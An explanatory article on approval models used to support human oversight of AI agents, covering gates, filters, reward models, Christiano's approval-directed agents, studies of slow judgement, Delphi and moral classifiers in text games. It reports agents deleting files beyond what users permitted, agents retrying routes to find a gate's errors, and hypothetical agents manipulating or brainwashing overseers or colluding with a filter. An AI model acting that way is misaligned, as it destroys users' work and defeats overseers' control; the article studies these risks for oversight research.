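# Models of Human Concerns and Approval as an Aid to Human Oversight of AI

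## Why overseers use models of human approval

An approval model is a computer model that predicts whether, or how strongly, a person would approve of something an AI system has done or is about to do. Developers build such models because AI systems now produce more output, and take more actions, than people can check. An approval model takes over part of the work of the overseer, the person whose judgement should govern the system. It can decide on an action while the overseer is busy, pick out cases that a person should review, or supply the score used to train another model. In each role, the system acts on a prediction that may be wrong about what the overseer would say. The prediction may also match the overseer's hurried judgement but not the one they would reach after looking properly.

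### Direct oversight and its limits

In direct oversight, a person inspects an AI's action or output and either decides whether to allow it or rates it. Most people encounter the first kind through AI agents, which are systems that use a language model (a program that generates text) to carry out tasks in many steps by running commands, editing files or operating websites. Before a step with consequences, the agent shows the overseer what it is about to do and waits for the overseer to allow or refuse it. For example, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. This was still the default setting when Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Ratings are used mostly in training. A developer asks someone to score a model's answer or pick the better of two, then adjusts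 the model towards what people rated highly. Refusing an action can prevent a particular harm, whereas a rating only affects later outputs.

The volume of material makes both forms difficult. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the overseer of a single agent would have to follow its written reasoning, the tools it selects and the inputs it passes to them, its changing plans, its exchanges with other software, and the content it produces. Developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts alone, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

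Agents also act faster than people read. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an incident, taken from a since-deleted Reddit post, in which a coding agent clearing out a test copy of a project followed folder links back to the real files and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes. Speed makes rating actions harder too. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people train simple programs by pressing keys. In their experience, a person can label each action when actions come several seconds apart, but not when several happen within a second. They did not study where the limit lies between those two speeds.

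Overseers are also limited by their expertise, and more time does not always fix this. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues based their proposal for learning from human feedback on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They concede that a bare yes or no to a hard question is about as difficult to check as to work out, although an accompanying explanation usually makes checking easier. An overseer may also be working outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who relies too heavily on an agent when it writes in a programming language new to the developer.

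Another problem is that people who approve prompt after prompt stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code accept well over 90% of the prompts they see. Mitchell and colleagues also claim that overseeing automated systems erodes the skill needed to oversee them, as Lisanne Bainbridge observed of automation in 1983. One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to weigh, while an agent takes a series of actions and expects the user to authorise each one as it comes. They describe the evidence that Bainbridge's point applies to AI agents as still emerging, so the claim about attention is better supported than the claim about skill.

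An approval model helps much more with overseers' limited speed and attention than with their limited expertise. It can check every action as fast as the agent acts, and its scrutiny doesn't decline over the day. But if people could not tell good work from bad in the cases they judged, a model that learns from their judgements will repeat their mistakes more consistently.

### Approval, preferences, concerns and proxies

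Approval is an overseer's judgment of whether a single action or output is acceptable. A preference is a ranking of alternatives, so a person may prefer one of two bad plans and approve of neither. A concern is something people would object to seeing harmed, whether or not they mentioned it in their instructions. An approval proxy is any measurable stand-in for informed approval, such as a click, a rating or a model's score.

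Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to tidy the team's shared folder. She would prefer the files sorted by project, but she approves the assistant's proposal to sort them by year because it is good enough. The assistant then asks to delete 60 "outdated drafts", and she clicks the button to allow it. One of them is a colleague's only copy of an unfinished report. She cares that nobody loses work, but this concern is so obvious that she didn't think to include it in the instruction. Her click is an approval proxy, and a log of clicks would suggest that the overseer was satisfied. Her considered judgement, meaning what she would say given enough time, information and help, would have been to refuse.

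Anthropic's guide to organising a desktop with Cowork, its agent for everyday computer work, lists rules on what to keep, archive or delete as optional, so a user can start the agent without stating any of these concerns. The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’* relays the account of Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and agreed when it asked to delete temporary Office files. The agent then deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. The AI Incident Database, a public register of such cases, dates the event to 7 February 2026 and adds that he later reported recovering the files with help from Apple. By his account, the agent deleted the folder during an attempted rename, which his permission did not cover. Even a perfect prediction of his answer to the request about temporary files would therefore not have protected the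 photographs. An approval model has to judge the action the agent actually takes and its effects, rather than a description of a similar action.

Requests can be as imprecise as approvals. In one incident logged at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent searched the shared server for matching branches and issued a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

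### Three kinds of approval model

A trained classifier learns from past cases, each labeled with a person's decision. The developer adjusts the program until its outputs match those decisions as closely as possible. For a new case, it returns a category (allow or refuse) or a probability that the overseer would approve. Such classifiers can be small and fast, and can run with little computing power. They are weakest on cases unlike those they learned from. For example, a classifier trained only on decisions about deleting and moving documents has little basis for judging the assistant's proposal to change who can open the folder.

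A reward model gives higher scores to outputs that people would rate more highly. Developers fit it to people's ratings or to their choices between pairs of outputs, then use its scores as the reward when they train another model. A score can show that one summary is slightly better than another, which a yes-or-no judgment cannot. But a reward model trained only on comparisons ranks outputs without establishing that any of them is acceptable.

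A language model prompted with rules needs no new training. The developer writes down what the overseer would and would not allow, adds the case at hand, and has an existing language model return a decision. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic built to take over most permission decisions, works this way. Its prompt contains fixed guidance on how to interpret an action and how to tell what the user authorised, along with three parts that users can edit: what counts as trusted, what to block, and what to exempt. Anthropic calls the result a classifier, though the underlying component is a general-purpose language model. A developer can change it by editing text, without collecting new decisions. However, it predicts approval only as well as the rules describe it, and often someone other than the overseer wrote the rules.

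### Gate, filter and reward

A gate is a check that allows or blocks an action before the agent carries it out. In the shared folder, a gate might block the deletion of any file that has no other copy. A filter selects cases for people to review. It might let the assistant move 400 files without comment and show the manager the dozen changes she would be most likely to question. A deferral happens when the model passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Many systems combine deferral with a gate.

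The third use is to provide reward in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries many actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. This takes an enormous number of tries. Leike and colleagues mention systems that need weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari video game, and no person could rate every move. In their scheme, the user gives feedback on a sample of behaviour, and a reward model learns from that feedback and scores the rest while the agent practises. They describe this as separating what the agent should achieve, which the user teaches, from how to achieve it, which the agent works out.

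The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the overseer uses the model of approval. If the model decides whether an action goes ahead, the error affects one action, and the overseer may notice the result. If it decides which cases people review, the error means that nobody looks at the case, which leaves little evidence for correcting the model. If it is used to train a new model, the new model learns the error and can repeat it wherever it runs.

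Developers built programs that act on predicted approval well before today's language models existed. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", proposed a framework in which a trainer watches a program work and presses one key for good and another for bad. The program fits a function Ĥ(s, a), which estimates the signal the trainer would give to action a in situation s, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimates need not be exact, so long as they rank actions in the trainer's order. When the trainer presses nothing, the program leaves its model unchanged, since the trainer may have looked away or may be content. In tests in 2009, nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines on average. The best methods without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of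 thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 500 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and the programs kept playing with the models they had learned. In 2018 Leike and colleagues listed TAMER alongside methods that learn from demonstrations and from human comparisons. In March 2026 Anthropic brought predicted approval to its coding agent with auto mode (9to5Mac, *Claude Code gives developers ‘auto mode,’ a safer alternative to skipping permissions*). The company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans in August, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

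### False approvals, false blocks and Goodhart's law

A false approval occurs when the model allows something the overseer would reject on considered judgement, and a false block occurs when it stops something the overseer would have allowed. Security engineers call similar errors false negatives and false positives, because they treat an alarm as the positive result. Anthropic, for instance, reports a false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions that its check lets through) and a false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions that it blocks). The terms match closely but not exactly, because an overseer may also reject an action that is unwanted but not dangerous.

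For a given model, a developer can usually reduce false approvals only by accepting more false blocks, and vice versa. Suppose the model returns a probability p that the overseer would approve an action, a false approval does harm A, and a false block does harm B. The expected harm is (1 − p) × A from allowing the action and p × B from blocking it, so allowing it is better when p is greater than A / (A + B). If losing a colleague's report is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption, the assistant should delete only when p exceeds 0.99. This calculation requires accurate probabilities and numerical estimates of the harms, both of which are hard to get.

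Error rates also mislead unless one knows how common bad actions are. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the overseer would reject 10 of them, a gate that misses 10% of the bad actions and blocks 1% of the good ones will make one false approval and about ten false blocks. More than half of its roughly 19 blocks will be mistakes. An overseer who sees mostly needless blocks may start overriding them without checking, or switch the gate off.

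Neither definition specifies how to find out what the overseer would have said. If a developer tests the model against clicks, the office manager's hasty click counts as the right answer, and a model that predicts it is marked correct even though the approval was false.

Using a proxy as a target makes this worse. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen without bad faith, because a model's score for an output reflects the output's real quality plus some error. Across ordinary outputs, the errors may be small and roughly cancel out. But a search for the highest score among thousands of candidates favours those with large positive errors, and the harder the search, the more of the gain comes from error. Leike and colleagues note that researchers measure quality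 with BLEU, a standard automatic score for machine translation, and with similar scores for generated images, but that optimising these scores directly yields degenerate results. Over-optimisation occurs when training against a proxy keeps raising the score while the quality it stands for falls.

An approval model faces this pressure most strongly when it supplies the reward in training, but it also faces it when used as a gate. An agent that is blocked and tries one route after another until something passes is also searching for the model's errors. The same search can find errors in human approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired overseers approve quickly, developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, and training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. In the shared folder, this training would favour an assistant that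 asks to remove "60 outdated drafts" over one that lists the files and flags the report that has no other copy. Mitchell and colleagues infer the loop from studies of attention and of flattery by chatbots, and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

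## Choosing which judgement the model should predict

Before collecting data for an approval model, a developer has to decide what the model should predict. It can predict approval of an action when the agent proposes it, or approval of the outcome after the action has had its effects. It can also predict either the overseer's first reaction or their considered judgement.

In the example of the office manager and the shared folder, the assistant deleted her colleague's only copy of a report. A week later, the manager sees a tidy folder and is pleased with it. An assistant that chose actions to earn this later verdict would have a reason to hide the loss but none to keep the report. If the model instead predicts what she would say when the assistant proposes the deletion, hiding the loss doesn't help, because she would also object to a plan to hide it. However, this limits the assistant to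 actions she would recognise as sensible in advance.

The choice between quick and considered judgement depends partly on how much time and work each takes to collect. Her click took a second and produced a record with no extra work, whereas opening 60 files to check their contents might take an hour. Developers therefore have the most data on quick judgements, which they least want to predict.

### Approval-directed agents

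Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for predicting considered approval of actions. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an agent that estimates how its overseer would rate each available action, on a scale from 0 to 1, after considering it at length. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer usually doesn't rate the actions, because the agent relies on predicted ratings.

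An agent with the goal of winning at chess should play good moves, while an approval-directed agent plays moves that the overseer would think are good. The approval-directed agent's play is therefore limited by whichever is weaker at chess, the agent or the overseer. Christiano argues that this limit is less restrictive than it sounds. The imagined overseer can think for longer than a real one would have time to, and can use computers, assistants and hindsight. They can also judge very small steps, such as which line of play the program should examine next, and many well-judged small steps could add up to a program that plays far better than the overseer.

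How the overseer assigns ratings also matters. Suppose the agent estimates a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. Christiano suggests rewarding a crossing only if the agent knows the bridge is safe, or penalising a wrong crossing far more than needless caution. If a needless detour were rated 0.999 and a collapse 0, the agent would take the detour. A model that predicts only yes or no doesn't capture how bad each error is, unless the developer supplies that information separately.

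In a later post on Arbital, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer. All three act on what the user wants in the short term instead of pursuing a distant goal.

### Learning from a small share of actions

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turns the rule into a training procedure in which one learning program, A, proposes actions and another, B, can challenge them.

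1. A proposes an action. With probability 99%, the system carries it out and moves on.
2. In the other 1% of cases, B decides whether to challenge. If it does not, the system carries out the action and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges, the overseer reviews the proposal. They can start other approval-directed agents to look for faults in it, and B gets the chance to challenge every action those agents propose.
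4. The overseer scores A at +1 or −1 according to whether the proposal seems good, and scores B in the same way according to whether the challenge was appropriate.
5. The system drops the proposal and asks A for a new one.

Out of 10,000 actions, about 9,900 would go ahead at once and 100 would reach B. If B challenged one in ten of those, the overseer would review ten. The programs learn only from scored cases, so A learns to act as if the overseer were about to look. The procedure is therefore a way to train A, but it is very poor at stopping bad actions, because a disastrous proposal has at most a 1% chance of being checked by B or the overseer.

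Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* also tries to define considered judgement exactly. Let J be a function that answers any question. Let R<sup>J</sup>(Q) be the answer a person would reach after a few days on question Q, free to experiment, consult friends and put any related question to J. Then J reflects that person's considered judgement if J(Q) = R<sup>J</sup>(Q) for every Q, meaning that further thought with J's help would not change any answer. A theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that at least one such function exists, provided J may answer partly at random, but the function may not give good answers. Christiano's counterexample is an answer that causes anyone who reads it to repeat it, which would satisfy the equation.

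To approximate J, a program predicts the person's answer 99% of the time and asks for help the other 1%, adding each answer it gets to its training data. Christiano's first version trained on randomly generated questions. He shows that this fails because almost all random questions are gibberish, so a predictor could be right on 99.999% of them and wrong on every question anyone cares about. He fixes this by drawing training questions from the same distribution as the questions the system has to answer. An approval model can fail in a similar way if its training data contains far more routine file moves than deletions.

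Christiano considers the objection that reflection may not help enough. A four-year-old with days to think would still have poor views on political economy, and a wiser being might say the same of adults. He replies that adults know to ask how they should approach a question, and he thinks there is "a good chance" that this makes the difference.

More reflection can also do harm. Someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that they were living in a simulation. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano therefore prefers to predict what the overseer would say after a few hours at their desk under normal conditions, which is also easier. In the simplest version he describes, a developer asks a system in plain language how the overseer would rate each action, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Developers can now ask a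 language model such a question, but they can check its answer only by having some overseers spend those few hours on it.

### Is approval safer than a goal?

Christiano's reasons for preferring approval to a goal are stronger in some cases than in others. One is that a goal has to be correct for every future the agent might bring about, whereas an overseer has to judge only the next action. Developers could then start with simple agents and strengthen the agent and the overseer together. But Christiano also tells the overseer to give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences. Those consequences are easy to see when the agent moves a file, but the overseer still has to judge possible futures when rating a plan that unfolds over years.

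He also argues that approval avoids locking in mistakes. An agent with the wrong goal may never correct it. In an unforeseen situation, an approval-directed agent does what the overseer would most approve of, and it can change its own design if the overseer would want that. This is true of the rule as he states it, but a trained approval model learns from past judgements, so it will keep predicting an opinion the overseer has abandoned until someone collects new judgements.

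The claim that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully" needs more qualification. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, Christiano expects a lackadaisical agent, not one that aggressively pursues a distorted version of the overseer's values. Gross errors should also be rare, because even a crude model of people would predict that users do not approve of being killed. Yet the manager's careless click shows that superficial approval can destroy a colleague's work even when the agent is not aggressive.

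Christiano also concedes that an agent that maximises approval might find and take actions that the overseer rates highly by mistake. He proposes making the agent's internal steps approval-directed too. The overseer would disapprove of a search for their own errors, so the agent would not carry one out. But he notes that common training methods adjust a system's internal workings only through its outward behaviour, which gives developers little control over how it reaches a decision. One of the doubts Rice collected in *Possibility of act-based agents* is that an agent picking the highest-scoring action is still maximising a score, and may run into the same problems as an agent with a goal. Christiano says that whether an intelligent agent can avoid internal goals is probably the most important question for follow-up research.

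The argument from deference is stronger. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano says that following the user's instructions, even when the agent seems to have a better idea, follows almost immediately from the design. An agent considering whether to take the user's brain apart to learn their wishes could easily predict that the user would disapprove. The overseer can also reward deferral directly. Christiano recommends that in high-stakes settings the overseer sometimes make the agent consult them even when it already knows the answer, so that it will also ask when it only seems to know. This argument assumes that the agent really does choose its actions by approval. Christiano says a proof of that would be roughly as reassuring as a proof that an agent was pursuing a suitable goal, so the design leaves that part of the problem as hard as before.

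Christiano offered these as arguments, not results. He thought a developer could implement his procedure with existing tools, but expected it to perform below the state of the art in most domains. Google DeepMind's later MONA method trains agents on approval of single steps, as David Lindner explains in an interview with Filan (2025).

### How far quick answers predict considered ones

If considered judgements are scarce, a developer might collect a few and fill the gaps with quick ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They had approaches like Christiano's partly in mind, and argued that a system that copies human decisions is promising only if it copies deliberate ones.

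Volunteers did two tasks. In the first, they estimated the probability that a numerical claim was true, such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg", without looking anything up. In the second, they judged whether a statement by a US politician or journalist was true and could search the web, with professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the standard. For numerical claims, each person answered within 15 seconds, could revise the answer for another 60, and then had another 180 to reach a slow judgement. For political statements, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The resulting dataset has 18,577 judgements on 2,379 numerical questions and 7,974 judgements on 1,769 political statements.

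The programs had to predict the probability a particular person would give as their slow answer. Evans and colleagues scored them by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual probability. To imitate a tight budget, they repeated the test after hiding most of the slow answers in the training data, leaving about 3% in the harshest condition. Lower errors are better:

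| Method | Politics, all slow answers | Politics, 3% of slow answers | Numbers, all slow answers | Numbers, 3% of slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Collaborative filtering (SVD) | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Predict the truth with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
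| Predict the average answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's answer from patterns in many people's answers, as film recommenders do. The regression pooled everyone's answers to a question and fitted how they changed with time. With all the slow answers available, the best method's error was about 29% lower than that of always guessing 50% on numerical questions, and about 10% lower on political ones. With only 3% of the slow answers, the reductions were about 19% and 7%. Quick answers therefore preserved around two-thirds of what was already a modest gain.

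Even that may overstate how useful quick answers are, because the slow answers were not very different from them, and a bigger gap would presumably make the quick answers less useful. People often began near 50% and grew more confident in one direction or the other, while confident first answers tended not to change. Slow answers were more accurate on average, though by less than the team had hoped. People had at most a little over four minutes for a numerical question, far less than the few hours Christiano had in mind.

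The regression ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person, so it could do well only on questions that other people had already answered. That makes it of little use for predicting approval of an action nobody has judged. Evans and colleagues blamed the small number of questions and the difficulty of telling real differences between people from noise. They called their dataset problematic and unlikely to be a good testing ground. They recommended either collecting far more questions and more answers per person, on tasks that reward longer research, or choosing tasks suited to language models already trained on other text.

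The rows that use the truth show that a program given every correct answer, which predicted that people would give that answer with full confidence, did much worse than one that always predicted 50%. People remain uncertain or wrong after thinking, so a good predictor of their considered judgement has to reproduce some of their errors. A model that is more accurate about the facts might therefore be less accurate about the overseer's judgement.

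### Plans the overseer does not understand

That limit matters most when the agent knows more than the overseer. Steven Byrnes (2026) explains the problem in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, drawing on an analysis by Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise a person's eventual evaluation has a reason to manipulate that person. If the agent instead checks each plan against the person's present judgement, a plan to brainwash them scores badly, because they would object to it now. But no one could inspect the billions of plans a capable agent might consider, so developers need a learned copy of the person's judgement. The copy may differ from the person, and even a faithful copy knows only what the person knows. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase means nothing to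 the overseer, so a copy of the overseer has no way to rate the plan.

Christiano proposes that the model predict the judgement of an overseer who has help. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, the overseer consults other AI agents, and each generation of agents helps people judge the next. He says the approach depends on three hopes: that AI systems can explain their choices nearly as well as they make them, that helpers let a person evaluate an explanation as if that person were as clever as the helpers, and that the agent cannot learn to corrupt the review.

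He gave reasons to doubt each of them. Training a drone to fly by judging its results is much easier than training one that can explain a particular motor command. He knew of no research on using one generation of a system to understand the next. He also withdrew an earlier safeguard, in which a less intelligent program filtered what the overseer saw. He had realised that the more intelligent programs might communicate with the filter, and that its lower intelligence would then guarantee nothing. He thought this might be a bad sign that more surprises would follow.

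Two papers developed the idea of an assisted overseer further in 2018. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents argue in short statements while a person judges which gave the more true and useful information. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds up a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier parts, and tested it in algorithmic environments. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, by the research organisation Ought, which worked with Evans and colleagues, explains how iterated amplification relates to their study. After each round of help, developers train a fast model to predict what the assisted person would say. In the early rounds, when the help is weak, this is close to predicting ordinary slow judgements.

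Byrnes rejects this whole line of work, iterated distillation and amplification (the IDA of his title). He doesn't think any of its algorithms would work very well, and he expects the resulting systems to be too weak to matter for his concern, superintelligent AI. Part of his argument is in a companion post, *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, which claims that a system cannot acquire people's ability to go on learning by imitating them. If a language model did keep learning, Byrnes writes in the discussion, the learning would come from code that keeps retraining it, not from the imitation. This matters for Christiano's imagined overseer, who may need to learn a new science before rating a plan. A model that has copied the overseer's present opinions may be unable to predict what the overseer would conclude after that study.

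One commenter on Byrnes's March post replies that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, has probably solved an open problem from the FrontierMath collection, so the case against bootstrapping may rule out things AI can already do. That would be evidence more about capability than about oversight, since mathematicians can check a proof in a way they cannot check a long-range plan. The same commenter suggests rewarding an AI for explanations that the simulated overseer understands, since the AI must have built its strange new concept out of others, some of them presumably closer to what the overseer knows. If no explanation works, the overseer should reject the plan. That rule would block nonsense, but it would also block some good ideas.

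### Byrnes's alternative: pride

Byrnes wants to keep approval-directed agents but drop amplification, and he looks to human pride for a working example. He imagines Alex, who admires an honest man named Hugh and takes pride in being honest himself. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could perhaps get it by tricking him. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines how Hugh would react to it, and the plan becomes unattractive before Hugh could learn of it. Byrnes attributes the good feeling behind pride to "Approval Reward", a drive he believes is innate in humans. He suggests that a future AI built on similar principles might have a similar picture of its human supervisor.

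The example makes it more plausible that an intelligent agent can care about approval without manipulating the person who gives it, but it is less useful as a design. Byrnes admits that Alex might still go through with the trick if other motives outweighed his pride. The Hugh in Alex's head may also be nothing like the real one. A commenter adds that an AI might come to want approval from other AIs instead of from people. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether his account leads to a safe system. He continued the search in July 2026 with *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which treats people's social and moral instincts as a possible starting point. A comment on that post describes how a similar goal could go wrong: an AI that single-mindedly wanted people to be pleased with its answer in the short term would try to be convincing instead of correct, and one that wanted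 them to be pleased in the long run might try to take over and brainwash them.

Pride narrows the difficulty with plans the overseer can't follow but doesn't remove it. In the discussion of his March post, Byrnes says that a string theorist might take pride in behaving in ways an admired figure would approve of, even if that figure couldn't evaluate any idea in string theory. Similarly, an approval model might reliably predict disapproval of lying or exceeding permission but be unable to tell whether a technical plan is sound. Another commenter asks what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Pride provides no dependable correction, since the admired figure may be dead or fictional. Christiano's procedure includes occasional reviews so that an overseer who is still available can be asked.

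## Modelling what people care about

An approval model can predict an objection only if it contains some information about the concern behind the objection. A model trained on the office manager's clicks would learn nothing about lost work, or would learn that she accepts it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) explains why people leave such concerns out of their instructions. People say what to do but forget the much longer list of what not to do, because their surroundings already satisfy it. For example, someone whose vases have always been intact doesn't think to tell a robot not to break them.

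Developers can model what people care about by collecting moral judgements, by writing principles for a language model to apply, or by inferring concerns from how people have already arranged the world.

### Judgements collected from people

Delphi is a language model that the Allen Institute for AI and several universities trained to predict how people in the United States would judge everyday situations. A public version went online in October 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports how the model performed. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million examples from four existing collections. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, which records people's verdicts on everyday situations. The other three collections contain short moral stories, clear-cut ethical cases, and social media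 posts that express prejudice. The team used templates to create additional examples from the recorded judgements, so the data contains fewer than 1.7 million separate human opinions. For instance, they reversed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and labelled the result as a statement people reject.

Delphi takes a description of a situation and returns a class (good, bad, or up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". On new examples from the same collections, its answers matched crowdworkers' verdicts 92.8% of the time. Training on 0.1% of the data, about 1,700 examples, gave 86.9% agreement. Presumably, the underlying language model had already learned much of the relevant knowledge from ordinary text, and training on the judgements taught it how to apply that knowledge.

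Delphi also took context into account. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context, and found that added details always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's. Agreement fell to 74.5% when they also compared how far the verdict moved. An approval model needs this ability because deleting a file can be harmless or disastrous depending on whether another copy exists.

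Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, and counted any refusal to affirm a right as an error. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements overall, but on 6.07% of those about economic groups such as poor or homeless people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the overall rate to 0.2%, so some of the errors may have come from Delphi interpreting the original wording as a claim about how the world is. Delphi also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it offensive. Most of the people who produced its training data were educated, white and American.

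Visitors to the public website found more failures. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors could also easily get racist or pro-genocidal answers from it. Jiang and colleagues later collected corrections to Delphi's answers to 78,131 of the visitors' queries and trained a new version on them, which reduced the human-rights error from 1.3% to 0.7%.

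### The dispute over average opinion

Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that better data would not fix a system like Delphi. They compare it to a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which the average of people's guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. Anyone could check that average by weighing the ox, but there is no such measurement for morality. Averages also tend to reflect the majority or the status quo. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model trained on those views could repeat them as moral verdicts.

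Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi describes participants' judgements without endorsing them. They argue that learning from many people's verdicts on simple cases leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules would. Their approach follows a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to look for patterns in many people's moral judgements. Rawls later added that principles of justice must correct those patterns, and Jiang and colleagues accept that this is necessary because people can share prejudices.

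Talat and colleagues reply that a program that tells people an action is wrong is prescribing what they should do, whatever its makers intended. They argue that societies revise their morals through open disagreement, as they did over slavery, but nobody can argue with a model's output or hold the crowdworkers behind it to account. This criticism is strongest when a model's verdict is final. An approval model can instead treat average opinion as evidence that someone might object, and leave the overseer to decide whether the objection is right. Talat and colleagues also complain that Delphi's training data mixes morality with other matters, as when Delphi called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad". That matters less here, because an overseer would want a warning about the allergy whether or not the issue is moral.

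They also suggest safety features that, like seat belts, work without a model of ethics. In the shared folder, the assistant could keep deleted drafts in a recycle bin for 30 days, which would protect the report even if no model had identified it as important. However, this works only for reversible actions, and only if someone notices the mistake in time.

### An early test in text adventures

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model of moral judgement could restrain an agent. It used 25 text adventures by Infocom, a games company of the 1980s, in which players type commands such as "open door". A team of students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking each place where something morally significant could happen. Each mark recorded whether the event was good or bad, whether it affected the player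 or others, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3, where theft was a 2 and murder a 3. When experts played the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned them points were immoral by the students' marks.

The agent, called CALM, used the language model GPT-2 to suggest commands and learned a value Q(c, a) for each command a in situation c, based on the points it expected to follow. Hendrycks and colleagues added a classifier trained on people's judgements of short everyday scenarios. It received each command as a sentence, such as "I take the lamp.", and returned a score f(a) for how immoral it was. The agent then chose among commands using an adjusted value:

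Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ × 1[f(a) > τ]

The term in brackets is 1 if the score exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The team set the penalty γ to 10, large enough to rule out nearly anything the classifier flagged. A theft worth 4 would fall to −6, below a harmless command worth 1.

The classifier cut average harm to others by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90 per episode, although the paper's text gives the drop as 64%. Harm here is the sum of the seriousness ratings. The share of available points the agent earned hardly changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the classifier with the students' own marks, harm fell to 0.13 and the agent still earned 3.52%. The penalty therefore worked well, and most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes. It scored only 63.4% on a hard test of moral judgement, and it was given the command without the scene, so it could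 not distinguish taking one's own lamp from stealing someone else's.

Two variations did worse. Subtracting the raw score instead of using a threshold left harm at 2.42 and reduced the agent's points, because small errors in the score affected every choice. Deducting 0.5 from the agent's reward for each flagged action left harm at 2.15.

The agent completed less than 4% of the games, so the lack of any real drop in its points is weaker evidence than it seems. The experts who finished the games caused an average of 14.12 harm, even though their routes included few unnecessary immoral actions. An agent that reached the later puzzles might have to choose between points and avoiding harm much more often.

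### Written principles applied by a language model

A principle can cover a concern before anyone has judged a case involving it. A developer can write one and have a language model do the rating that people would otherwise do:

1. The developer writes principles in plain language, such as "prefer the response less likely to destroy work that someone may need".
2. A language model receives a principle, a situation and two possible responses, and picks the response that fits the principle better.
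3. The system stores this choice, or the probability the model gives to each response, in place of a human rater's choice.
4. The developer trains a reward model on many such choices.

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. An AI model used written principles to judge which responses were less harmful, while people continued to judge helpfulness, and these judgements were used to train a reward model. A gate that allows or blocks an AI's actions can apply written principles directly, without a reward model, as Claude Code's auto mode does with its rules.

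Written principles partly address Talat and colleagues' complaint about accountability, since people can read a principle, dispute it and see who wrote it. But written principles also give their writer more influence over the results. Principles can also conflict, as rules against lying and against hurting people do in Jiang and colleagues' example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings. The language model then has to weigh them, and its weighting may differ from the overseer's. It also needs the relevant facts. A rule against destroying needed work protects the report only if the rater has the information that no other copy exists.

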